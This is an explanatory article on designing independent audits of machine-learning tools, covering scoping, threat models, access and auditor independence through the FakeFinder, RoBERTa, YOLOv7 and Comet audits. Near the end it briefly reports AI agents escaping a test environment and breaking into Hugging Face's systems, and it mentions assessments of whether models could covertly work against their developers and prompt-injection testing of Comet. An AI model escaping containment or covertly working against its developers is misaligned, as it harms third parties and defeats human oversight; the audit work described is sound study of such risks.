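# How independent audits of machine-learning tools are designed: scope, threat models and findings

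## What an independent audit of a machine-learning tool is

An independent audit of a machine-learning tool is a time-limited examination by people who did not build it. The auditors state their questions at the start, collect evidence on each, and write a report that helps others decide whether to rely on the tool. A machine-learning tool's behaviour comes from example data as well as written rules, so reading its code does not show how it will handle new inputs. Hospitals, banks and recruiters use such tools, and a mistake can leave a patient without treatment or an applicant without a job.

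Descriptions of an audit's purpose differ a little, even within one organisation. IQT Labs is the research subsidiary of IQT, a not-for-profit investor that serves the US national security community. In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen, then deputy director of IQT Labs, describes the aim as establishing whether models perform as intended. IQT Labs' *Saisiyat is where it is at* describes it as looking for "potential unforeseen problems". Most audits need some of both, but auditors can check performance against an intention only if someone has written the intention down, whereas looking for unforeseen problems involves examining areas that nobody has made claims about.

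### Benchmarks, red teams, certificates and in-house tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known answers, used to score many models. Developers use benchmarks to improve their systems, which turns the score into a target. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, separate benchmarks from independent assessment for this reason. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they would withhold assessment data from developers. A high score can also miss serious faults. FakeFinder, a deepfake detector built at IQT Labs, took five of its six models from the top five places in a public competition with more than 35,000 submissions, and its auditors still found serious faults in it. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, reports that detection tools in general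 often underperform in real-world use.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to make a system fail. An audit can include one, but the term is used loosely. In *AI Assurance*, for example, Brennen and Ashley use "red teaming" as another name for internal auditing. It still helps to distinguish the two, because a red team has done its job once it has found a way to make the system fail, while an auditor also has to ask what happens when nobody attacks and an ordinary user misreads a routine output.

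Certifying a product means declaring that it meets a published standard, so certification needs a standard with a pass mark. For many questions about machine-learning tools, no such standard exists. Brennen's example is the AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community, a set of questions that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in June 2020. It has a section on mitigating bias, but does not specify how to test a model for bias or when a bias amounts to a significant risk. Chadda and colleagues likewise find it difficult, for most such issues, to prescribe a defensible threshold for "good enough". Auditors therefore tend to report what they found and leave the verdict to the reader. But audits without clear standards "often devolve into tech-washing and marketing exercises", according to slides on the FakeFinder audit published by the Philadelphia Fed (2022).

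Testing by the developer costs the least and is done by the people who know the system best. Chadda and colleagues acknowledge the saving but think that builders are the people most biased towards what a system can do, and that outsiders may be better placed to find its limits. In-house tests are also of little use to outsiders who never see them. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, found no documented method or results for a safety evaluation of the AI browser Comet, although its developer, Perplexity, had published research on defending against one class of attack.

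### One video's path through a deepfake detector

People often use "model" and "tool" interchangeably, and an auditor can't afford to. The model is the trained network alone. The tool is the model plus the code, interface, data stores, documentation and hosting through which people use it. FakeFinder shows how much sits between the two. Suppose an analyst has a short clip of a politician and wants to know whether it is a deepfake, meaning a video that someone has made or altered with a deep-learning model. The descriptions in Brennen and Ashley and in a companion piece on security, Ashley and Brennen, in *AI Assurance*, give roughly this path:

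1. The analyst uploads the clip.
2. The API, the part of the software that accepts requests and files, receives the clip and writes it to a temporary file under the name that came with it.
3. The API copies the clip into cloud storage rented from Amazon.
4. Six detector models, which run on rented machines of their own, each compute a prediction of whether the clip is fake.
5. The front end, the part that the analyst sees, gathers the six predictions and displays them.
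6. The analyst reads the screen and decides what to do about the clip.

Only the fourth step uses models. The rest is ordinary software and human judgement. A working copy of FakeFinder needs at least eight rented machines, a storage bucket, a shared file system and a registry that holds packaged copies of the detectors. Things can go wrong at any step. An attacker could send a file with a malicious name at step 2, or tamper with a stored detector before step 4. At step 6, the analyst could read too much into the result even if every component worked as its programmers intended.

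An auditor will want to know about each detector's training data, the examples it learned from, and its weights. Five of FakeFinder's six detectors learned from videos of paid actors that Meta, then Facebook, collected for the competition and labeled to show which were fake. The weights are the large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Together with the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), they make up the model. Someone could copy the weights to obtain what the model has learned, or change them to alter its predictions.

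A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. If "positive" means that the tool flags a video as fake, then:

- a true positive is a fake that the tool flags;
- a false positive is a genuine video that the tool flags;
- a true negative is a genuine video that the tool passes;
- a false negative is a fake that the tool passes.

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of genuine videos, FP / (FP + TN). The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of fakes, FN / (FN + TP). In an invented batch of 1,000 videos, 50 are fake, and a detector flags 40 of the fakes and 95 of the genuine videos. Its false negative rate is 10/50, or 20%, and its false positive rate is 95/950, or 10%. It judges 895 videos correctly, for an accuracy of 89.5%, while a useless detector that flags nothing would score 95%.

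The two error rates alone don't show whether the detector is good enough. Brennen argues that nobody can tell whether a false negative is worse than a false positive, or how many of either are too many, without knowing what the tool is for. A newsroom that holds back a genuine video loses some time, but an intelligence analyst who accepts a fake one may pass a false report to superiors.

How much auditors can examine depends on their access. With black-box access they can send inputs to the tool and read its outputs, which is enough to estimate error rates. White-box access adds the weights, the code or the training data. Ashley read FakeFinder's source code and found the weakness in how it handles file names. He might well have missed it if he had only uploaded videos and watched the predictions.

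### Four audits

Four published audits supply most of the worked examples in what follows.

The first is the audit of FakeFinder, which IQT Labs carried out between July and September 2021. The core team was Andrea Brennen, whose background is in human-centred design, and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer who specialises in security. Two founders of BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that works on AI liability and later became Luminos.Law, gave legal input. It was IQT Labs' first AI audit, and the team kept it small because an audit that takes unlimited time would be no use as a routine step.

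RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, is a component that programmers build into other software, not a complete tool. IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa* explains that the auditors had to assume a use for the model before they could assess its risks. They chose the task of finding names in documents. For the security work they also had to choose the surrounding software, and they picked Jupyter Notebook, a program that data scientists commonly use to write and run code. Other language models present the same difficulty. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, argue that existing audit procedures fail to meet the challenges of language models, partly because people can adapt one model to so many tasks. IQT Labs added two data scientists, a quality-assurance engineer and a data visualisation expert to the original pair. The six worked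 over several months of 2022, and the list of audits in Chadda (2023), *A Practitioner's Perspective*, dates the report to December of that year.

YOLOv7 finds and labels objects in images and live video. Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan released it as an academic project, but companies have since built it into commercial products. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it in 2023 on its own initiative. The firm invited the maintainers to take part but never heard back, according to its *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*. According to the full report, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), two consultants worked out what could go wrong between 30 May and 2 June, and two others reviewed the code between 7 and 16 June. Each pair's work counted as two engineer-weeks.

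Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the open page and the browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives Comet its highest autonomy rating because it works on its own once a user has started a task, while some rivals stop to ask for approval. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant before launch, and the testing took place in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* appeared in February 2026 and omits the size of the team and the length of the job.

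Auditors can be independent to different degrees. Brennen and Ashley audited FakeFinder, which their colleagues had built, and they describe the work as an internal audit. Comet's developer paid another company to audit it. Nobody at Academia Sinica asked for the YOLOv7 review. None of these auditors built the tool they examined, which is the minimum test of independence. But their ties to the developers differ, and readers should weigh the audits accordingly.

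### Accidents as well as attacks

Before the FakeFinder audit, IQT Labs and BNH.AI collected 169 failures of AI tools that the news media had reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen and Ashley report that 95% of them were unintentional. In those cases, developers had not validated a model properly or had trained it on data with a bias that nobody noticed, or the model had relied on an irrelevant feature of the data. Very often, someone had expected too much of a tool or misunderstood its output.

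The 95% figure is uncertain because, as Brennen and Ashley say, failures reported in the press are only a fraction of those that occurred, and probably not a random sample. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about successful attacks, and careful attackers leave nothing to report, so the true share of attacks could well be higher. The collection also ends in 2021, before assistants like Comet gave attackers many more targets. Later collections keep the same division. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 incidents and sorts six mechanisms of harm into intentional and unintentional ones. In the incident data behind the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is generating deepfake videos. This suggests a good deal of deliberate harm, though mostly from people using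 AI tools to cause harm rather than attacking the tools.

An audit has to look for accidents as well as attacks. Even if the press had missed several attacks for each one it reported, accidents would still make up most incidents.

The methods come from two older traditions. One is security code review, from software engineering, in which reviewers trace where outside data enters a program and look for places where an attacker could use it to cause harm. Trail of Bits, founded in 2012, has reviewed the Linux kernel, among other systems, in this way. The other is the audit of algorithms, from social science, where researchers measured discrimination by sending employers or landlords applications that differed only in a detail such as the applicant's name and comparing the replies. IQT Labs used a very similar method on RoBERTa, swapping the names of characters in novels and checking which ones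 the model still recognised. For FakeFinder, IQT Labs and BNH.AI compared the detectors' results across race and gender. One reproducible flaw is enough to prove a hole in the code, but finding a gap between groups takes many inputs, and statistics to tell it from chance.

An audit that draws on both runs through these stages, though a given audit may leave some out (the YOLOv7 review did not measure how often the model misidentifies objects):

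1. Set the scope: which version, parts and uses the audit covers, and which questions it is to answer.
2. Settle who pays the auditors and what they may see.
3. Build a threat model, a list of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and through which part of the tool.
4. Choose the test inputs.
5. Measure the error rates, overall and for separate groups.
6. Probe the code and the model for weaknesses.
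7. Decide which observations count as findings, and how serious each one is.
8. Report the findings, to the developer first where publication could help an attacker, and check the repairs.

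## Setting the scope

The scope is the written statement of which version, parts, uses and questions an audit covers, and which it leaves out. Auditors agree on it with whoever commissioned the work, or write it alone if nobody did. If the scope omits a tool's upload page, readers can't conclude anything about that page from a report with no findings.

Writing a scope takes seven decisions, and it helps to make them in this order:

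1. Fix the version. A name is not enough. IQT Labs looked for bias in a multilingual variant called RoBERTa XLM, for example, and the results need not hold for other members of the family. For open-source software, auditors can name a commit, which is a saved state of the code with its own identifier. For a tool that runs on the developer's machines, they record the release number, the settings and the dates of testing.
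2. State the intended use: the task, users, inputs and conditions for which the developer says the tool is fit. If the client plans to use the tool differently, the auditors write that down too.
3. List the developer's claims. These appear in documentation, sales material, the interface and often the product's name.
4. Turn the claims into questions that evidence can answer, and add questions about harms that no claim mentions.
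5. Mark each component as in or out of scope.
6. Set the time and the people. Skills limit an audit as much as hours do, since a team without a security engineer can't say much about whether an attacker could get in.
7. Write down what the audit will not cover, and extend the list if time runs short.

Auditors can test a tool against its developers' specific claims. FakeFinder's developers called it a deepfake detector. Brennen and Ashley compared that claim with the data behind it and came to believe that every fake in the competition's training videos was a face swap, in which one person's face replaces another's. Users could not have learned this from the documentation or the interface. Trail of Bits went further in comments to the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The firm argued that where no legal standards exist, accountability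 practices can have an impact only by assessing claims that a developer has already specified and by setting out the argument about the system's risks.

But a list of claims is too short on its own. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes a system that meets its requirements from one that is safe. A system can do everything its makers intended and still hurt people. For example, a deepfake detector might perform exactly as promised, and an official might still use its rare false positives to dismiss genuine footage of a crime. Past failures are a good source of further questions. The RoBERTa auditors searched the AI Incident Database for earlier failures of language models, according to Brennen in *IQT Labs releases audit report of RoBERTa, an large language model*.

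### FakeFinder: cutting a framework down to three months

IQT Labs started from the AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community, which has far more questions than a small team could answer rigorously in three months. Brennen and Ashley therefore chose four perspectives: ethics, the user experience, bias and cybersecurity. They then kept the four sections of the framework relevant to these perspectives, which cover a system's purpose and risks, human judgement and accountability, bias and objectivity, and testing.

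Each perspective covered a different part of the tool. Cybersecurity covered the infrastructure and software, bias covered the detector models and their training data, user experience covered how the screen presents results, and ethics covered the analyst's work. Together they covered every step from the upload of a clip to the decision about it, but no step in full depth.

The team narrowed each part of the audit further. For ethics, Brennen and Ashley imagined one use, an intelligence analyst sifting through found videos in a situation where manipulated footage would deserve extra scrutiny. For security, they took two questions from the framework: whether anyone had tested the tool for threats at all levels, from the software to the model, and whether anyone had dealt with the resulting risks. The team examined only the Amazon cloud set-up that FakeFinder's documentation describes, because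 it didn't have time to list all the ways a user could misconfigure Amazon's services. It also left out fuzzing (sending a program a wide variety of inputs to see whether any break it) because few ready-made tools can generate suitable video frames. Brennen and Ashley call the result "by no means an exhaustive test".

BNH.AI tested only two of the six detectors, Selimsef and NTech, for bias. It compared results for people whom the auditors perceived as East Asian, Black, South Asian, White, female or male. Brennen and Ashley recommend repeating the tests on the other four detectors.

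A framework saves time and protects the auditors from the accusation that they picked only questions they could answer. But its writers had no particular tool in mind, so none of its questions would have led the auditors to ask about face swaps.

### YOLOv7: eight questions and a list of components

Trail of Bits asked only about security and the quality of YOLOv7's code. Crighton and colleagues name the target as commit 3b41c2c and list eight questions, which come to this:

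1. Does the code have security flaws that would make any threat in the threat model possible?
2. Can a malicious dataset or model file exploit the system?
3. Can someone who already has access to the network or the machine take over a computer that runs YOLO?
4. Can an attacker run code on someone else's machine through a tampered dataset, model or configuration file?
5. Does the code do its complex arithmetic correctly and safely, with proper tests?
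6. Are the outside software packages that YOLO relies on up to date?
7. Does the code follow good practice for the Python language?
8. Could the project improve its automated building and testing?

The fourth question is a good one because a single working attack is enough to answer "yes". A "no" would be less conclusive, since it would mean only that two people hadn't found an attack in the time they had. The last question is weak because the answer is "yes" for almost any software project.

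The auditors also listed 23 components in a table, from the public Internet down to a file of cached image labels. They marked two as out of scope: other programs running on the same machine, and third-party software packages. They still considered how threats involving either could directly affect the components in scope, but did not study threats to the excluded components. The audit therefore covered an attacker tampering with a package to take over YOLO, but not a search for new bugs in the package. Other auditors could copy this rule, because readers can't tell from "out of scope" alone whether an audit also ignored the threats that excluded components pose to the rest of the system.

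The audit took four engineer-weeks, which limited what the reviewers could cover. They looked less closely at some utility code, such as logging and plotting. They also didn't have time to examine every model component in detail or to check the code against the academic papers that specify it, so they could only partly answer the fifth question. They reported that the arithmetic lacked tests and documentation and that one part risked dividing by zero, but they couldn't say in general whether the arithmetic was correct. A reader who saw only the list of eight questions might assume that the audit had answered them all equally well.

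### RoBERTa: a model without a use

The FakeFinder audit examined a tool, but RoBERTa could only be audited as a model. IQT Labs had to invent a task for RoBERTa, finding names in documents, before it could write its audit questions. It could then ask, for example, whether the model finds Russian or Arabic names as reliably as English ones.

The invented use also made it possible to judge how much an error would matter. Brennen says risk depends on both the probability of a failure and how serious its consequences would be, and testing a model can measure only the probability. A missing name could spoil an intelligence assessment, but the same error would hardly matter in a program that suggests tags for holiday photos.

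For the ethical part of the audit the team got stuck. Brennen compared the task to evaluating "the ethical implications of a hammer", and concluded that auditors can examine some things in a model by itself but need to know the use before they can assess the rest. The line falls roughly like this:

| Questions for a model alone | Questions that need a tool |
|---|---|
| How many names of a given kind does it miss? | How many missed names are too many? |
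| Do small changes to a name alter the result? | Could an attacker get such changes into the documents? |
| What did its training data contain? | Does the user know what the training data lacked? |
| Can the file that holds the weights carry hidden code? | Who can replace that file? |

Brennen expected the team to audit mostly tools and systems from then on. Auditing models can still be useful, because many products can use the same model and a weakness found in it may affect them all. But when auditors invent a use for the model, their findings depend on that use. The RoBERTa results apply to name-finding, and the security flaw the team found in Jupyter affects people who use the model through Jupyter.

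A stated use also gives auditors a point at which to stop testing. The team tried more than a dozen languages before it found one, Saisiyat, in which RoBERTa did markedly worse. The world has over 7,000 languages, too many for anyone to test. If the client's documents are in four languages, the scope can name those four and list the others as untested.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD). A car's ODD might be motorways in clear weather. Safe driving in those conditions is weak evidence that the car will drive safely on city streets or in snow, and defining the ODD makes that limit explicit.

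Khlaaf argues that auditors should assess the risks of an AI system separately for each intended use. Most audits of algorithms, she writes, examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which people will use it. This approach is intractable for general models that can handle text, images and more, because they have too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Older safety fields do not attempt such general assessments. An aviation authority, for example, certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and has no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

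She proposes describing the domain under five headings:

- the application, such as journalism or health;
- the people involved, from users to those whose data trained the model, with the exact role of any human who checks the output;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise;
- the protected characteristics of people whom the system could harm, such as race, age or disability;
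- the assets at stake, such as data, money and equipment.

Assessors have to consider every heading, including those where they expect no risk.

Some faults exist whatever the use, and these seem to count against Khlaaf's argument. A program that lets strangers overwrite its files is insecure in both a newsroom and a bank. The YOLOv7 review, which Khlaaf took part in a few months later, did not focus on a single use. But it concluded that YOLOv7's code is unsuitable for applications that are critical to security or need high availability, such as autonomous vehicles. The auditors could find the flaws without an operational design domain (ODD), but they needed some idea of the use to say who should worry.

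Users don't stay inside a tool's operational design domain (ODD). An audit of a chatbot as a writing aid doesn't assess its medical advice, but people will ask it for medical advice anyway. A developer can also use an ODD as an excuse, by limiting it to the conditions in which the tool does well. Auditors should therefore compare the stated domain with how people actually use the tool, and report any large gap. Khlaaf's position paper bases its case on an analogy with older safety fields, but other fields have taken up the idea. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, for example, uses ODDs in proposed methods for meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

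Developers of road vehicles usually describe an operational design domain (ODD) through scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out at dusk. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes describing it through data instead, by specifying the parameters that define the domain and the kinds of data the system could encounter in operation. This approach suits a deepfake detector because length, resolution, compression and the number of faces are easy to measure. One experimental detector displays part of its domain next to its result. The University at Buffalo's *Result Details* (2025) gives the scope as audio, or video of a single face, preferably centred and facing the camera. A journalist with footage of four people at a table can see from this that the score may mean little.

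### Audits that stop at the model

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026), Davis, Martin and Moon review audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They call these system integration audits, after a long-established practice in aerospace. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58.

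The reviewers found that such audits cover three areas. Some examine the connections between components, for example whether the software that passes patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors. Others examine how a system fits its surroundings, such as how doctors use its recommendations when deciding whom to treat first. The rest trace the output of one AI system into another.

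Even in this selected group, much of the attention went to the model. Technical performance was the quality assessed most often, in 69% of the documents, and most of those assessments measured the model with figures such as accuracy. Many authors then presented these figures as the performance of the whole system. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a 2025 audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, measured only the model. Only 28 of the 58 documents dealt with how users interact with the system. Six assessed compatibility (whether the connections between parts work as they should), and four assessed oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions). About two-thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an approach rather than applying an existing one.

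An audit that tests only a model can miss changes in its performance when it is used inside a tool. Suppose auditors measure a detector's false positive rate on original video files, but the tool's upload page shrinks every clip to save space. The model then receives different inputs from those in the test, so its error rate may change even though its weights have not.

The review can't show how common model-only audits are, because the reviewers chose documents that looked beyond the model. The proportion 58 out of 4,259 isn't an estimate either, since the larger figure includes duplicates and many documents that don't concern AI audits. Davis and colleagues cite a more direct count by Rismani and colleagues in 2025, which found that more than 57% of proposed measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. However, auditors may use some of these measures far more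 than others. The databases also favour academic work, so the review probably under-represents commercial audits.

### A one-page scope for a newsroom

People who verify information increasingly turn to detection tools, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. Suppose a newsroom is about to adopt a deepfake detector and asks an auditor whether it is accurate.

Nobody can answer that question without knowing the version of the tool, the kind of video, which errors matter and how many the newsroom could tolerate. They would also need to know the threshold, the score above which editors will treat a clip as suspect. Brennen and Ashley recommended that an organisation planning to use FakeFinder decide in advance how confident a prediction must be before anyone may act on it.

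Each week, readers send the newsroom about 200 genuine clips, and its editors have time for ten unnecessary second checks, or 5% of those clips. The question for the audit is therefore whether, at a threshold of 0.7, release 4.2 of the detector flags more than 5% of genuine clips like those readers send. If the auditors run 400 such clips and the detector flags 31, the observed rate is 7.75%, which is above the limit. The newsroom can then raise the threshold and accept more missed fakes, find more editors, or choose another tool.

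The full scope fits on a page. All its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for the audit | A false alarm could delay true news, and a missed fake could put a false story on the front page. |
| Version | Release 4.2, default settings, tested 2–27 March. The vendor will announce any change during those weeks. |
| Intended use | Editors check readers' clips before publication. A flag sends the clip to a second editor. Nobody publishes or rejects a clip on the score alone. |
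| Operating domain | Clips of 5 to 60 seconds with at least one visible face, after compression by a messaging app. |
| Claims to check | The detector "spots all major types of deepfake", "works on compressed video" and "deletes uploads within 24 hours". |
| Question 1 | Does the detector flag more than 5% of 400 genuine clips at a threshold of 0.7? |
| Question 2 | Does it miss more than 15% of 400 fakes, or more than 25% of any one type among face swaps, altered lip movements and fully generated people? |
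| Question 3 | Can anyone outside the newsroom view a clip that an editor has uploaded, and do clips disappear after 24 hours? |
| Question 4 | Can at least eight of ten editors explain correctly what a score of 0.7 means? |
| In scope | Upload page, API, detector model, results screen, stored clips. |
| Out of scope | The vendor's cloud provider and the newsroom's publishing system, except where a fault in either could directly affect the parts in scope. |
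| Evidence | The vendor's documentation, a description of the training data, and interviews with the vendor's lead engineer and three editors. |
| Time and people | One data scientist and one security engineer for four weeks each. |
| Not covered | Still images, audio without video, live streams, fakes that someone has designed to fool this detector, and any later release. |

The first row follows the Philadelphia Fed slides on FakeFinder, which give a reason before the objective, the model and the standard. The reason was a worry that a detector might work better for Biden than for Obama. The row on evidence comes from DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a fill-in template whose scope paragraph lists the system, the date, the people interviewed and the material the reviewers read. An auditor who fills in that row early learns sooner if the vendor won't supply something.

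### How scopes fail

A client can narrow the scope so much that the audit misses a serious danger. If IQT Labs had agreed to examine only FakeFinder's six models, on the grounds that the rest was ordinary web software, it would have missed the API flaw that could let a stranger take over the whole system. Scope can also be limited without either side meaning to hide anything. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors could not get the access they needed for more. In another audit, at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Auditors should record who asked for each exclusion, why, and which question it leaves unanswered. If a client excludes the part of the system that the main question concerns, the auditors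 should drop that question from the scope or turn down the job.

The version may also change during an audit. If a vendor updates its detector in the third week, the results from before and after the update describe different tools. Even careful auditors can be inconsistent about which version they cite. The YOLOv7 report names commit 3b41c2c as its target, but many of its links lead to commit 84932d7, and others lead to the project's main branch, which changes whenever the maintainers update it. Readers who follow those links may see code that differs from what the auditors reviewed.

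Auditors can keep a frozen copy of open-source code. If the tool is hosted, they can run the same 50 clips on the first and last days and compare the scores. A difference suggests that something has changed, although matching scores don't prove that nothing has. The scope should also say what happens after a change. AI Assurance Lab, at the University of Massachusetts medical school, sets out a workable rule in *Reports, Remediation and Reassessment*. The lab decides whether a change needs a limited reassessment or a new full one, and confirms the scope, schedule and fee in writing before it starts. Many audits have no such arrangement, and Chadda and colleagues observe that auditors typically perform an audit once and then discard it.

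Readers can also mistake a narrow audit for a general approval. Brennen and Ashley's overview of the FakeFinder audit warns that the tool's results may be biased and gives a figure for one detector, but it does not mention that the tests covered only two of the tool's six detectors, a detail given in a later post. In this case, a misreading would only make people more cautious, but if both detectors had passed, a reader could have taken the result as clearance for all six. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* calls disclosure of an audit's scope and methods critical for understanding and comparing audits. It is safest to state the limits in the same sentence as the result. "We found no way for outsiders to view uploaded clips in release 4.2" is harder to misuse than "the detector is secure".

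## Securing independence and access

A developer who controls the auditors' pay, access or report can keep even a well-scoped audit from finding much. The parties should agree on these terms before testing starts, while the auditors can still turn the job down. Once they have signed, the contract may stop them from mentioning an embarrassing flaw they find.

### Terms to agree before testing

Auditors can depend on a developer without taking a fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, gets free computing and access to unreleased models from AI companies but takes no other payment from them. METR has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they are careful because they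 want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

A declaration of interests should therefore list free services, other contracts and the auditors' past jobs as well as the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A simpler safeguard is for the buyer to choose the auditor. For example, a newsroom that wants a deepfake detector audited can pick the auditor itself and ignore the vendor's suggestions.

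Publishing the results causes the most trouble for auditors' independence. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the results, as the post states at the top (METR, 2026). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. This process gives each company a full account, but outsiders can't tell how much the companies withheld unless the auditors are allowed to say.

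According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

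A reasonable contract gives the developer a fixed period to correct factual errors and repair flaws, and lets it request redactions only for reasons listed in the contract. The auditors keep control of their conclusions and may state where they removed something. The contract should also set out how to settle disagreements about whether a passage is confidential. For a small audit, the two sides could name an outside expert to read the passage and decide within ten working days.

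An audit contract also needs a clause on how much time the evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release, but received four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of the evaluation. NPR reports that AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

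Auditors who work without the developer's consent also face a legal risk. Trail of Bits could review YOLOv7 uninvited because anyone can download its code. But testing a hosted tool may break its terms of service, and the developer could close the tester's account or sue. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects good-faith testers from such action. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for legal and technical safe harbours for AI testers, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Software security already has legal protections and rewards for outsiders who report bugs.

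A very broad safe harbour could also protect careless testers. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour targeted safe harbours, which protect only auditors who follow established best practice. Auditors with a contract can add similar protection to it by listing the permitted tests, accounts and dates and including the developer's promise not to take action over them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

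In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators who work inside AI companies and publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a deal to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either firm's press release.

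OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in a single large training run.
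- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

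Assessors' access falls well short of an employee's. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff outside a pre-approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had in October described the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits the magazine criticises come largely from the published terms.

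thezvi makes a more serious criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Goodfire's work, the post adds, looks a lot like contract research. Even so, the four have far more time than the investigators of an earlier incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

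### What each kind of access can show

| Access | Questions it can help answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | How often is the tool wrong on these inputs? Do the errors differ between groups? | Why it errs, and whether ordinary users get the same model |
| Output scores | How close was a decision to the threshold? Would another threshold work better? | What in the input produced the score |
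| Weights and gradients | What is the smallest change to an input that flips the result? | Whether the surrounding software is safe |
| Code | Can a malicious file do damage? Does the tool alter inputs before the model receives them? | How the model handles new inputs |
| Training data | Which people, languages or types of fake were missing? | How much the gap matters in use |
| Internal documents | What did the developer test, know and decide before release? | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
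| Staff interviews | What happens in practice? What should the auditors have asked about? | Whether the staff remember correctly and speak freely |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Auditors can use them to calculate which changes to try, whereas someone with only the interface has to guess.

The kinds of access in these rows don't build on one another, so an auditor can interview staff without seeing the weights. FakeFinder's auditors discovered the flaw in file names from the code and the reliance on face swaps from the training data, and the weights would have revealed neither. It makes sense to request the access required to answer each audit question. Answering the newsroom's question about false alarms requires 400 clips and their scores, while checking whether uploads disappear after 24 hours requires inspecting the storage.

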